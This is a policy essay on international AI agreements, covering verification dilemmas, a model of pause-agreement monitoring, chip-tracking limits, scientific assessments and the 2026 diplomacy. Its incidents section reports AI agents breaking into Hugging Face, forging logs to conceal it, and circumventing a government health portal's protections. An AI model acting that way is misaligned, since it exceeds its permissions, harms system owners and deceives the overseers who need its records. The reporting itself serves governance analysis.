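This trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, because inspectors need to see more when they can't tell them apart. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, because wider use means each inspection is likely to reveal more about other activities.

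| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits, at first without inspections | Warships, aircraft and tanks: limits that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since about 1970: no agreed limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it over time. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed.

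Vaynman and Volpe also place military AI in the dead zone. The same chips and training methods can produce a model that writes software and one that picks targets. The same data centre can run both, and an operator may need only minutes to switch a model from one task to another. The outside of the building doesn't show which task a model is doing. AI also has many uses, since running another copy of a trained model is cheap and banks, laboratories and armies can all use it. Inspectors with full access to a developer's systems could learn about much of this, and might even take a copy of the model.

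But this placement concerns limits on military uses. A frontier safety agreement might instead cap the size of training runs or require tests before release, whoever the customer is. Inspectors would then have to find out how much compute a developer used and which model it trained, but they wouldn't have to decide whether the purpose was peaceful. Because the largest data centres are easy to spot and few companies make the chips, large-scale compute seems to belong nearer to warships, where the main problem is that inspectors might see more than they need to, while finished models stay in the dead zone.

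For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with them instead of what states possess. One such limit is the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. Vaynman and Volpe concede that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, so limits of this kind would be a poor safeguard against losing control of an AI system.

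### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. When anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no treaty body could investigate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that defectors eventually exposed the programme. The first important one reached Britain in 1989. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect companies' secrets.

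Nuclear agreements have gone much further in monitoring. Under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each side could inspect suspect sites at short notice. At some missile factories, inspectors from the other side kept watch day and night and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

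Inspectors still miss things. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work. But the IAEA could then inspect, and its findings led to UN sanctions and eventually to the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring. Insiders or exiles provided the first public evidence in both the Soviet biological case and the Iranian nuclear case, but only the nuclear regime had a way to turn that evidence into an official finding.

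The comparison may slightly overstate how much inspection helps, since the biological treaty lacks inspectors partly because biology is hard to inspect. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, so inspectors might have missed the Soviet programme too. AI has something in common with both nuclear technology and biology. A large training run, like uranium enrichment, needs a big industrial site, but a small team could modify a finished model in an ordinary office.

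### The agreement clock

Inspectors also have to find a breakout early enough for others to respond before it becomes decisive. The time a party has to detect and answer it is called the response window. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models how this window changes while two countries pause frontier development. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If it secretly continues development during the pause, that help fades as it gets closer, because the paused leader has fewer ideas left to copy. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

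The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, as in the two-state games described earlier. Each country gets C = 2.5 if both pause, T = 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, R = 1.0 if both race, and S = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a country detects the other's breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both get R.

Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, so a breakout has a chance of e^(−mw) of going unnoticed for the whole window of w months. Cheating is then worth R + (T − R) × e^(−mw) on average. This is no better than honesty if m is at least

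ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w.

With these payoffs, the top line is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. When the window is 12 months, the countries need 0.032 findings a month, which gives them only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to deter a breakout, because a cheater with a 32% chance of getting 1.0 and a 68% chance of getting 3.2 averages 2.5, the same as an honest country.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than it gains from pausing together instead of racing, so m can be no more than

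(C − R) / 27,

or 0.056. The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The models don't improve, so the visible gap between the countries stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner.

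| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. If each also needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, they can sustain the pause only until month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, they need a window of 13.8 months and can't make an agreement at all.

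Halving the cost of monitoring extends the date to month 31.8. After that month the game no longer applies, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed, so the date is not a prediction that cooperation would fail then.

An agreement can also last longer under terms where both countries do the same amount of safety research during the pause and can verify it. This makes pausing together safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5, which is still much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case.

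### Why near-equals have less time

The follower in the main example has much less compute than the leader, so it depends on the leader's ideas. A follower with as much compute as the leader would rely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as it catches up and speeds up as more chips arrive. If it also started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the original price. At half that price, the two could at least begin an agreement.

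If the countries' models are equally capable, a country that cheats takes the lead at once, and how long the pause can last depends on how large a lead the cheater needs to win. If it needs what would normally be 12 months of progress, the pause can last until month 12.4. If it needs only six months of progress, Gan finds the countries can't sustain a pause at all.

This gives some support to the idea that a secure lead makes restraint less risky. By the model's simpler formula, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research speed or the speed at which the leader's ideas spread gives the leader about 0.6 months more to respond. American chip controls could therefore make a pause easier to police, even though they give Beijing a reason to distrust the country proposing it.

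### What the dates depend on

Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations, not estimates, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The date also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

In the model, a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout would then matter only if the follower could do something important with its temporary lead. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, which leaves out false alarms. Even when the agreement is acceptable to both countries, racing remains a stable outcome if each expects the other to race.

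A low chance of detection may be enough to deter a calculating cheater but not to reassure a nervous government. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The most that both countries would spend on monitoring, 1.5 each, gives a 49% chance of catching a breakout at the start of the pause. For a 90% chance, each would have to spend about 5.2, more than twice the total value of pausing.

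A shared fear of catastrophe can make governments want an agreement but also weaken the threat that enforces it. Gan also tests much higher risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% in a full pause. In that case, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous and the threat more believable, so the agreement becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

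Gan's most important omission is the harm that monitoring can do to the inspected country's security, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory. Gan counts only the resources that countries spend on monitoring, but each unit of monitoring could also expose secrets that the inspected country values. At the start of the pause, Gan's countries can bear a total burden of up to 47 per unit, and the resources already account for 27. The agreement would therefore not start if the secrets exposed by each unit were worth more than 20 to the inspected country. Inspections could also speed up a breakout if the follower's inspectors brought home the leader's ideas.

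These choices affect the dates more than they affect whether the window shrinks. As long as a secret programme can use the new chips, it will need less time to catch up with models that have stopped improving.

### What inspectors could check now

Frontier training takes thousands of chips running for months, so most verification proposals start with the chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that each declared use of compute is what the developer says it is and that there are no large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

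Inspectors could do part of this in a known data centre today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips, match each one's unique identifier, and compare the electricity the building uses with what those chips should need. A large mismatch would suggest that the site has undeclared chips. Inspectors could also audit the site's security. They might easily confirm that the chips are safe from theft, but confirming the same for a model may be much harder.

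Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks on what chips are computing, which a chip count doesn't show. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying. States could start these with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

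Like the sensor at the missile factory, the technical layers could reduce the trade-off between transparency and security. A device could check whether a training run matched the developer's declaration and report only the answer, so the model and its data would never leave the building. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these devices, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

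Each country would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a security processor for the same AI chip, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then get past the checks by hiding a flaw in its own processor. Inspectors would also take apart some finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, randomly testing one in every thousand devices would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching at least one.

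Hidden data centres are the weak point in monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that inspectors could control known chips, switching them off if necessary, and track new ones, because few companies can make them. Existing chips in unknown places are harder to monitor. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it located hold only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

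Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 of these chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel or a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a state were hiding a site, inspectors could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end would be hard to hide. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

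A site just too small for satellites to find would still be useful to a cheater. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a month, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Stricter proposals require finding much smaller sites. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the same speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the training limit, so anyone who obeyed the chip limit would have little room to cheat. But satellites couldn't find a group of 17 chips, so the draft relies on sales records, informers, surprise inspections and intelligence agencies. It would also restrict research into better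 training methods, which inspectors can't count, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

Better training methods make monitoring harder, because developers can train equally capable models with less compute and therefore in smaller buildings. Gan's model holds the cost of monitoring fixed, but in practice the cost could rise while the time left to respond shrinks. New monitoring devices would have the opposite effect. Limits on making new chips would help with both problems, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include them.

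Governments can already inspect some of what their own developers do. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Dario Amodei has proposed that frontier companies give an independent evaluator continuing access while they train a model, which the Chinese rules don't provide. A rival government would learn little from either arrangement unless it could check the inspectors' reports.

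### Checks instead of trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once headed Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks an agreement can work without trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that the two countries need to agree on which catastrophes to avoid and on early warning signs that would oblige both to slow or pause particular kinds of development, but not on privacy, censorship or military AI. Perfect verification is impossible, she writes, so the aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is the better choice.

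Gan's model supports her argument on one point, since a 32% chance of detection was enough to deter a breakout at the start. It also shows that her argument depends on the victim being willing to carry out its response and having enough time to do so. Past arms control inspections also required some trust. To accept inspections, Saddam had to believe that the inspectors weren't helping to overthrow him, even if he didn't trust American promises. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying, but this works only if both sides trust the inspector.

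Wagman's warning signs also differ in how easily outsiders could check them. An unusual rise in compute use is the most promising, because inspectors could compare it with chip counts and power records. Other signs include AI systems doing more of the research that improves AI, and models trying harder to manipulate the tests that measure them. Evidence of these would be in a developer's internal records and its staff's memories, so a rival government would need either access that no AI agreement yet provides or an insider willing to talk.

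## Shared evidence and serious incidents

Monitoring can show a government what its rivals are doing, but not whether those activities are dangerous enough to need an agreement. Governments rely on scientists to judge that, and sometimes on evidence from accidents.

### How experts change what governments want

Peter Haas called the experts who persuade governments in this way an epistemic community. In a 1992 article he defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. A whole profession rarely qualifies. Economists, for example, have similar training but often disagree about causes.

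Haas thought these expert networks gain influence when officials are unsure what to do. The experts define the problem and the options, some take posts in ministries, and the government gradually changes its view of its own interests. He drew partly on the 1970s talks on Mediterranean pollution. Algeria at first suspected that richer countries wanted to hold back its industry, but it came to support the clean-up after environmental scientists gained influence in its government.

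Oran Young argued in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989) that uncertainty can also help countries reach agreement. Negotiators often can't tell how a general, long-lasting rule will affect their own country years later. This "veil of uncertainty" gives each of them reason to choose a rule their country could accept in any position.

Suppose a rule on outside testing would cut the chance of a disaster by 30 percentage points, and the disaster would do 10 units of harm to each of two states. The rule then spares each state an expected 3 units of harm. It also imposes a burden of 5 units, but only on the state whose developers reach the testing threshold first. If each state thinks the two are equally likely to be first, each expects a burden of 2.5 units, and both sign. If one is 90% sure that its own developers will get there first, it expects a burden of 4.5 units and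 refuses.

A dispute over the size of the danger can block the same deal. A state that thinks the rule would cut the chance of disaster by only 20 percentage points values it at 2, so it refuses even if it doesn't know who will bear the burden. Governments may also distrust whoever gives the warning. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, criticised AI companies in September 2026 for putting the risk of catastrophe at 10% while lobbying for protection from liability, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

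In a 2012 experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups of ten players could avert a costly disaster by paying enough into a common fund. Most groups succeeded when they knew how much was enough, even if they didn't know exactly how bad the disaster would be. When they knew only a range for the amount needed, almost all failed, because each player could hope that a little less would do. Governments are in a similar position with AI, since nobody knows how much restraint would prevent a loss of control. But governments also disagree about the evidence, whereas the players all had the same information.

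### What governments knew about ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

After that the danger seemed to shrink. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. The chemical company DuPont cut back its search for CFC substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna, promising research and cooperation but setting no limits on CFCs.

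Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Proof that chlorine caused the ozone hole came too late to produce the Montreal Protocol. When governments signed the treaty, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, shifting winds or the solar cycle was responsible. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive evidence for chlorine during the last weeks of the talks, and the scientists announced their first findings two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates had left the hole out of the negotiations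 because nobody could explain it. The political scientist Karen Litfin thought it mattered anyway, because it made delegates readier to accept the more cautious reading of uncertain forecasts. Both may be right, since the hole could have frightened delegates even if they had agreed not to discuss it.

By 1987, when they adopted the Montreal Protocol, governments shared an account of how CFCs could destroy ozone, measurements showing that the gases were building up, and an assessment by about 150 scientists from 11 countries, but they had no agreed figure for the damage. The protocol therefore counts against the claim that states must agree on the size of a risk before they limit it. Even so, better evidence seems to have helped later. In March 1988 an expert panel found that ozone had also declined over the populated north, DuPont promised within days to stop making CFCs, and in 1990 the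 protocol's members agreed to phase them out completely.

Haas credited the Montreal Protocol largely to atmospheric scientists and their allies in American agencies and the UN. Young's "veil of uncertainty", the idea that states agree more easily when they can't tell who will gain, explains less of it. European officials suspected that American companies were ahead on substitutes for CFCs and would profit from a ban, but the delegates still reached a deal.

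### Why agreement on climate science was not enough

The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, even though climate scientists have had everything that Haas's theory seems to require. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and they approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995 and called that influence unequivocal in 2021.

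Climate change differed from ozone depletion mainly in the cost of acting. A few companies made CFCs and could sell substitutes, while fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. Governments can learn from shared evidence how much damage a danger would do, but that doesn't make prevention cheap. A few companies make frontier AI, as was true of CFCs, but governments expect much of their future growth to depend on it, which makes it more like fossil fuels. Scientific consensus about AI, if it came, would therefore probably do less to bring about an international agreement than the ozone case suggests.

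### Two scientific assessments of AI

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, the British government provides its staff, and about 30 countries and several international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises research on misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, but recommends no policies. China has taken part from the start. Bengio told *Time* magazine that the United States did not back the 2026 edition.

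The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and a wider subject. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and in February 2026 appointed the 40 members whom the secretary-general had recommended. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to United Nations records. The United States had asked for the recorded vote and objected to the panel's existence, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, LexisNexis (2026) reported. The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier.

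Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN talks on AI, compares the panel with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of reports, while the AI panel must publish every year and can issue shorter, less reviewed briefs in between. Governments have no formal say over the AI panel's findings. Developing countries had wanted a modest link to governments, but richer countries refused any channel through which a government might interfere. This protects the panel's independence, but it means that no government has endorsed the findings. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

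The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its central finding was that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI systems can do. The report also describes a problem for policymakers, who need evidence to act but may find that it is too late by the time the evidence is clear. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said it included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it also adds to the delay, because few scientists have studied new dangers.

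These bodies only partly fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Their members have recognised expertise and common standards of evidence, but they don't share a policy, and they differ over how to talk about the danger. Bengio has warned the Security Council about losing control of AI. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the UN panel, said that spreading fear did little good and that scientists should work out what they can and can't know. The two assessments are also not fully independent, because Bengio leads or helps to lead both. Neither has much support from the government whose companies lead the field.

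### Whether institutions need a crisis

Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Young had also listed outside shocks among the things that help negotiators succeed.

The thesis is hard to test because anyone who starts with a famous institution and looks back will usually find a disaster. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima and after the failure of the Baruch Plan, so the bombs alone can't explain its timing. Governments created the World Trade Organization in 1995 after years of ordinary bargaining. Many disasters also produce little. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 didn't lead governments to add inspectors to the biological weapons treaty.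 After the outbreak of Covid-19, governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States left the talks before the end. A crisis seems to make an agreement more likely but not to determine whether governments reach one.

The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant is a more useful comparison for AI. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until two days later, after a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments including the Soviet Union signed a convention that requires a state to report nuclear accidents whose fallout could harm other countries. The shock produced a quick agreement on a narrow rule that put little burden on governments. Everyone could measure the fallout, and reporting an accident didn't require any country to give up a reactor.

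### From the July break-in to the September summit

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nearly 700 agents took part and forged logs to hide their actions, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). OpenAI and outside researchers described the attack in detail in late August. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website that spring.

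In another incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending got around the protections on an Australian government health statistics portal. It reached files that were not public, but apparently no patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

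A burst of diplomacy followed in the second half of September. Some of it would have happened anyway, because the UN General Assembly meets every September and the American and Chinese presidents had already planned to meet. The table separates the reasons participants gave from the order of events.

| Step | Timing | Incidents that participants cited |
|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Agreed in May, before the break-in | None in the official results |
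| US-China incident channel | American proposal on 20 September | None in the official results; Bessent named "uncontrollable agents" as a possible danger |
| Leaders' call for control of frontier AI | 21 September | Recent cases of AI systems gaining unauthorised access |
| UN panel's report on agents | 21 September | The Hugging Face break-in |

The leaders' call is the clearest case of influence. Its signatories wrote that AI systems had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real systems, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also cited warnings from scientists and technology executives, so the incidents were not their only reason. The Australian breach can't have influenced most of them, because Albanese revealed it two days after the launch. He had signed the call, but it is unclear whether he knew of the breach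 when he agreed to sign.

Trump and Xi had already agreed to AI talks between their governments at their May summit, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported, so the break-in did not cause them. The worry then was Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. Officials wanted to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting such models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Bessent gave a different explanation, saying he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead.

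The break-in may have changed what the two sides discussed. In May the stated concern was people misusing AI. By 21 September Bessent was talking about an "incident line" and about agents that nobody controls, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. This shift would fit the break-in having influenced the talks, but Bessent mentioned Hugging Face only when he argued that OpenAI's managers were responsible for the break-in. China's foreign ministry published a list of results that establishes the channel but doesn't include a reason for it. Reports before the talks had mentioned other American concerns, including a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos and the copying of American models through their output.

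The two leading governments did not react as if they faced a crisis. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that a week before the talks, China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and rejected American companies' calls to slow down. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. This was the least demanding measure available, and governments made a similar choice after Chernobyl.

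Young's veil of uncertainty may help explain why the two governments chose this measure. Both can predict which of them a cap on compute would hurt, but neither knows whose agents will next break into whose systems. They may be less uncertain than this suggests, though, because all the incidents described here involved American developers. Chinese officials might reasonably expect to receive more warnings than they send, while American officials might suspect that Chinese companies just disclose less.

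The channel also needs a sign of trouble that both sides recognise, as Chernobyl's fallout was. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA already differ over what should count. Paul Triolo would expect an alert when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would have met Triolo's standard if it had happened in China, but probably not Chan's, since no serious harm from the agent has been reported.

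### National controls and secrecy

A shock can also push governments apart. In February 1946 newspapers revealed that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. That summer, while the United States was proposing international control of atomic energy, Congress passed a law that stopped American officials from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb during the war. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the United States tightened its own rules on dangerous germs. That December it also tried to end the international talks on inspections for the biological weapons treaty.

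The first American response to Mythos was national as well. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government reviews the cybersecurity risks of frontier models before their release. Chesterman notes that the government classified the process for setting the benchmarks. Secrecy may be sensible, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, but other governments can't learn much from a test they can't see. At the Security Council meeting, Michael Kratsios rejected centralised control and urged countries to build their own expertise, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms and more cooperation across borders.

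Companies can also withhold evidence. OpenAI initially chose not to disclose some of its incidents, as Outlook India reported, and anger like Albanese's could make developers either more open or more careful about what they write down. The UN panel nevertheless published a report on the Hugging Face break-in about two months later. Its scientists wrote that agents may become able to understand their safety limits and evade them, but did not predict a serious loss of control, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. They also found that basic security had been neglected. They could judge this case because OpenAI and outside investigators had released so much information about it.

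### Research that rivals could share

Rivals that won't share their secrets could still produce some evidence together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the risk of working together depends on the kind of research. Joint work could advance dangerous abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. They think methods for verifying what developers are doing and shared protocols for safety work may be suitable areas for cooperation.

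Verification research looks for ways to prove facts about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it, and does little to make the system more capable. Each side also has a reason to take part, because it won't trust a device that only its rival designed. The main danger is that engineers from the two sides who study chips together may learn how to attack each other's. Protocols are even safer in one respect, because two governments can agree on how to contain a runaway agent without exchanging models, data or code.

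Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to contain some of the knowledge it is meant to protect, and the results show what a country's models can do. Two governments could avoid part of this problem by sharing how to run a test but not the questions.

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for sharing a safety idea without the details. In 1962 an American defence official publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of the weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States could reveal the principle because a lock on a Soviet bomb would make Americans safer without making the bomb more powerful. But some AI safety methods are harder to separate from a model's capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes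 it more useful to an army, so a government may hesitate to share it even if it would reduce the risk of an accident.

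## Domestic politics, changes of leader and industry pressure

A government that wants an agreement, accepts the evidence for it and knows how to verify it may still be unable to get it approved at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments and also with legislators, ministries, companies and voters at home, and needs a deal that both groups will accept.

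### The two-level game

A country's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of deals that its domestic groups would approve. A deal can succeed only if it lies in both countries' win-sets. Suppose the United States and China are dividing the burden of a safety agreement, and each government could get approval at home for carrying up to 60% of it. Any American share from 40% to 60% would work. If Congress would accept no more than 50%, the range shrinks to between 40% and 50%, and the American negotiator can get a better deal by truthfully saying that Congress would reject a larger share. If Congress would accept no more than 35%, no deal is possible, because China would have to carry at least 65%.

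A narrow win-set, meaning a small range of deals that could win approval at home, helps a negotiator up to a point. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, American officials repeatedly told Panama that the treaty needed the votes of 67 senators. But a narrow win-set also makes a country a less reliable partner. Putnam distinguishes governments that break a promise for gain from those that can't get the promise approved, a failure he calls involuntary defection. Inspectors can deter deliberate violations but can't prevent involuntary defection.

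Leaders of dictatorships also have to bargain at home over international agreements. In 1930, Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. China's leaders presumably also need some support from the party, the army and large companies. Outsiders see little of that bargaining, so a Chinese negotiator would find it harder to prove that domestic opposition rules out further concessions.

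Disagreement at home can sometimes make a deal easier. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of the people who must approve a deal want version A and would reject B, 45% want B and would reject A, and 10% would accept either. Under simple majority rule, either version can win with 55%, so the negotiator has two deals to offer. If 90% want A and would reject B, only A can pass. But if approval takes two thirds, as it does for American treaties, the divided country can't pass either version.

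Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Within each government, a minority already wanted the policy that other governments were demanding and used that pressure to win the argument at home. Putnam concludes that neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic supporters would have been enough alone.

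### Treaties and executive agreements

The US Constitution requires two thirds of voting senators to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. The 17 least populous states, with about 7% of Americans, elect 34 senators. President Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but only 48 senators voted for it in 1999. The political scientist Robert Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries to sign fewer agreements than small trading nations, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail.

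A president's reputation affects how much they must concede to get an arms treaty through the Senate. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* that a president who wants to cut weapons whether or not the other side does might sign a deal that the rival will break, so senators learn little from the signature about whether the deal is safe. A hawkish president's signature is more convincing. A dovish president can compensate by winning over a senator who knows the subject and is hawkish enough for colleagues to trust, usually by agreeing to spend more on defence elsewhere. President Obama got the New START nuclear treaty approved in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear forces. President Carter came close to a similar bargain for an earlier missile treaty, SALT II, until a series of crises turned opinion against the Soviet Union. Presidents Nixon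 and George W. Bush had no such difficulty getting their treaties approved.

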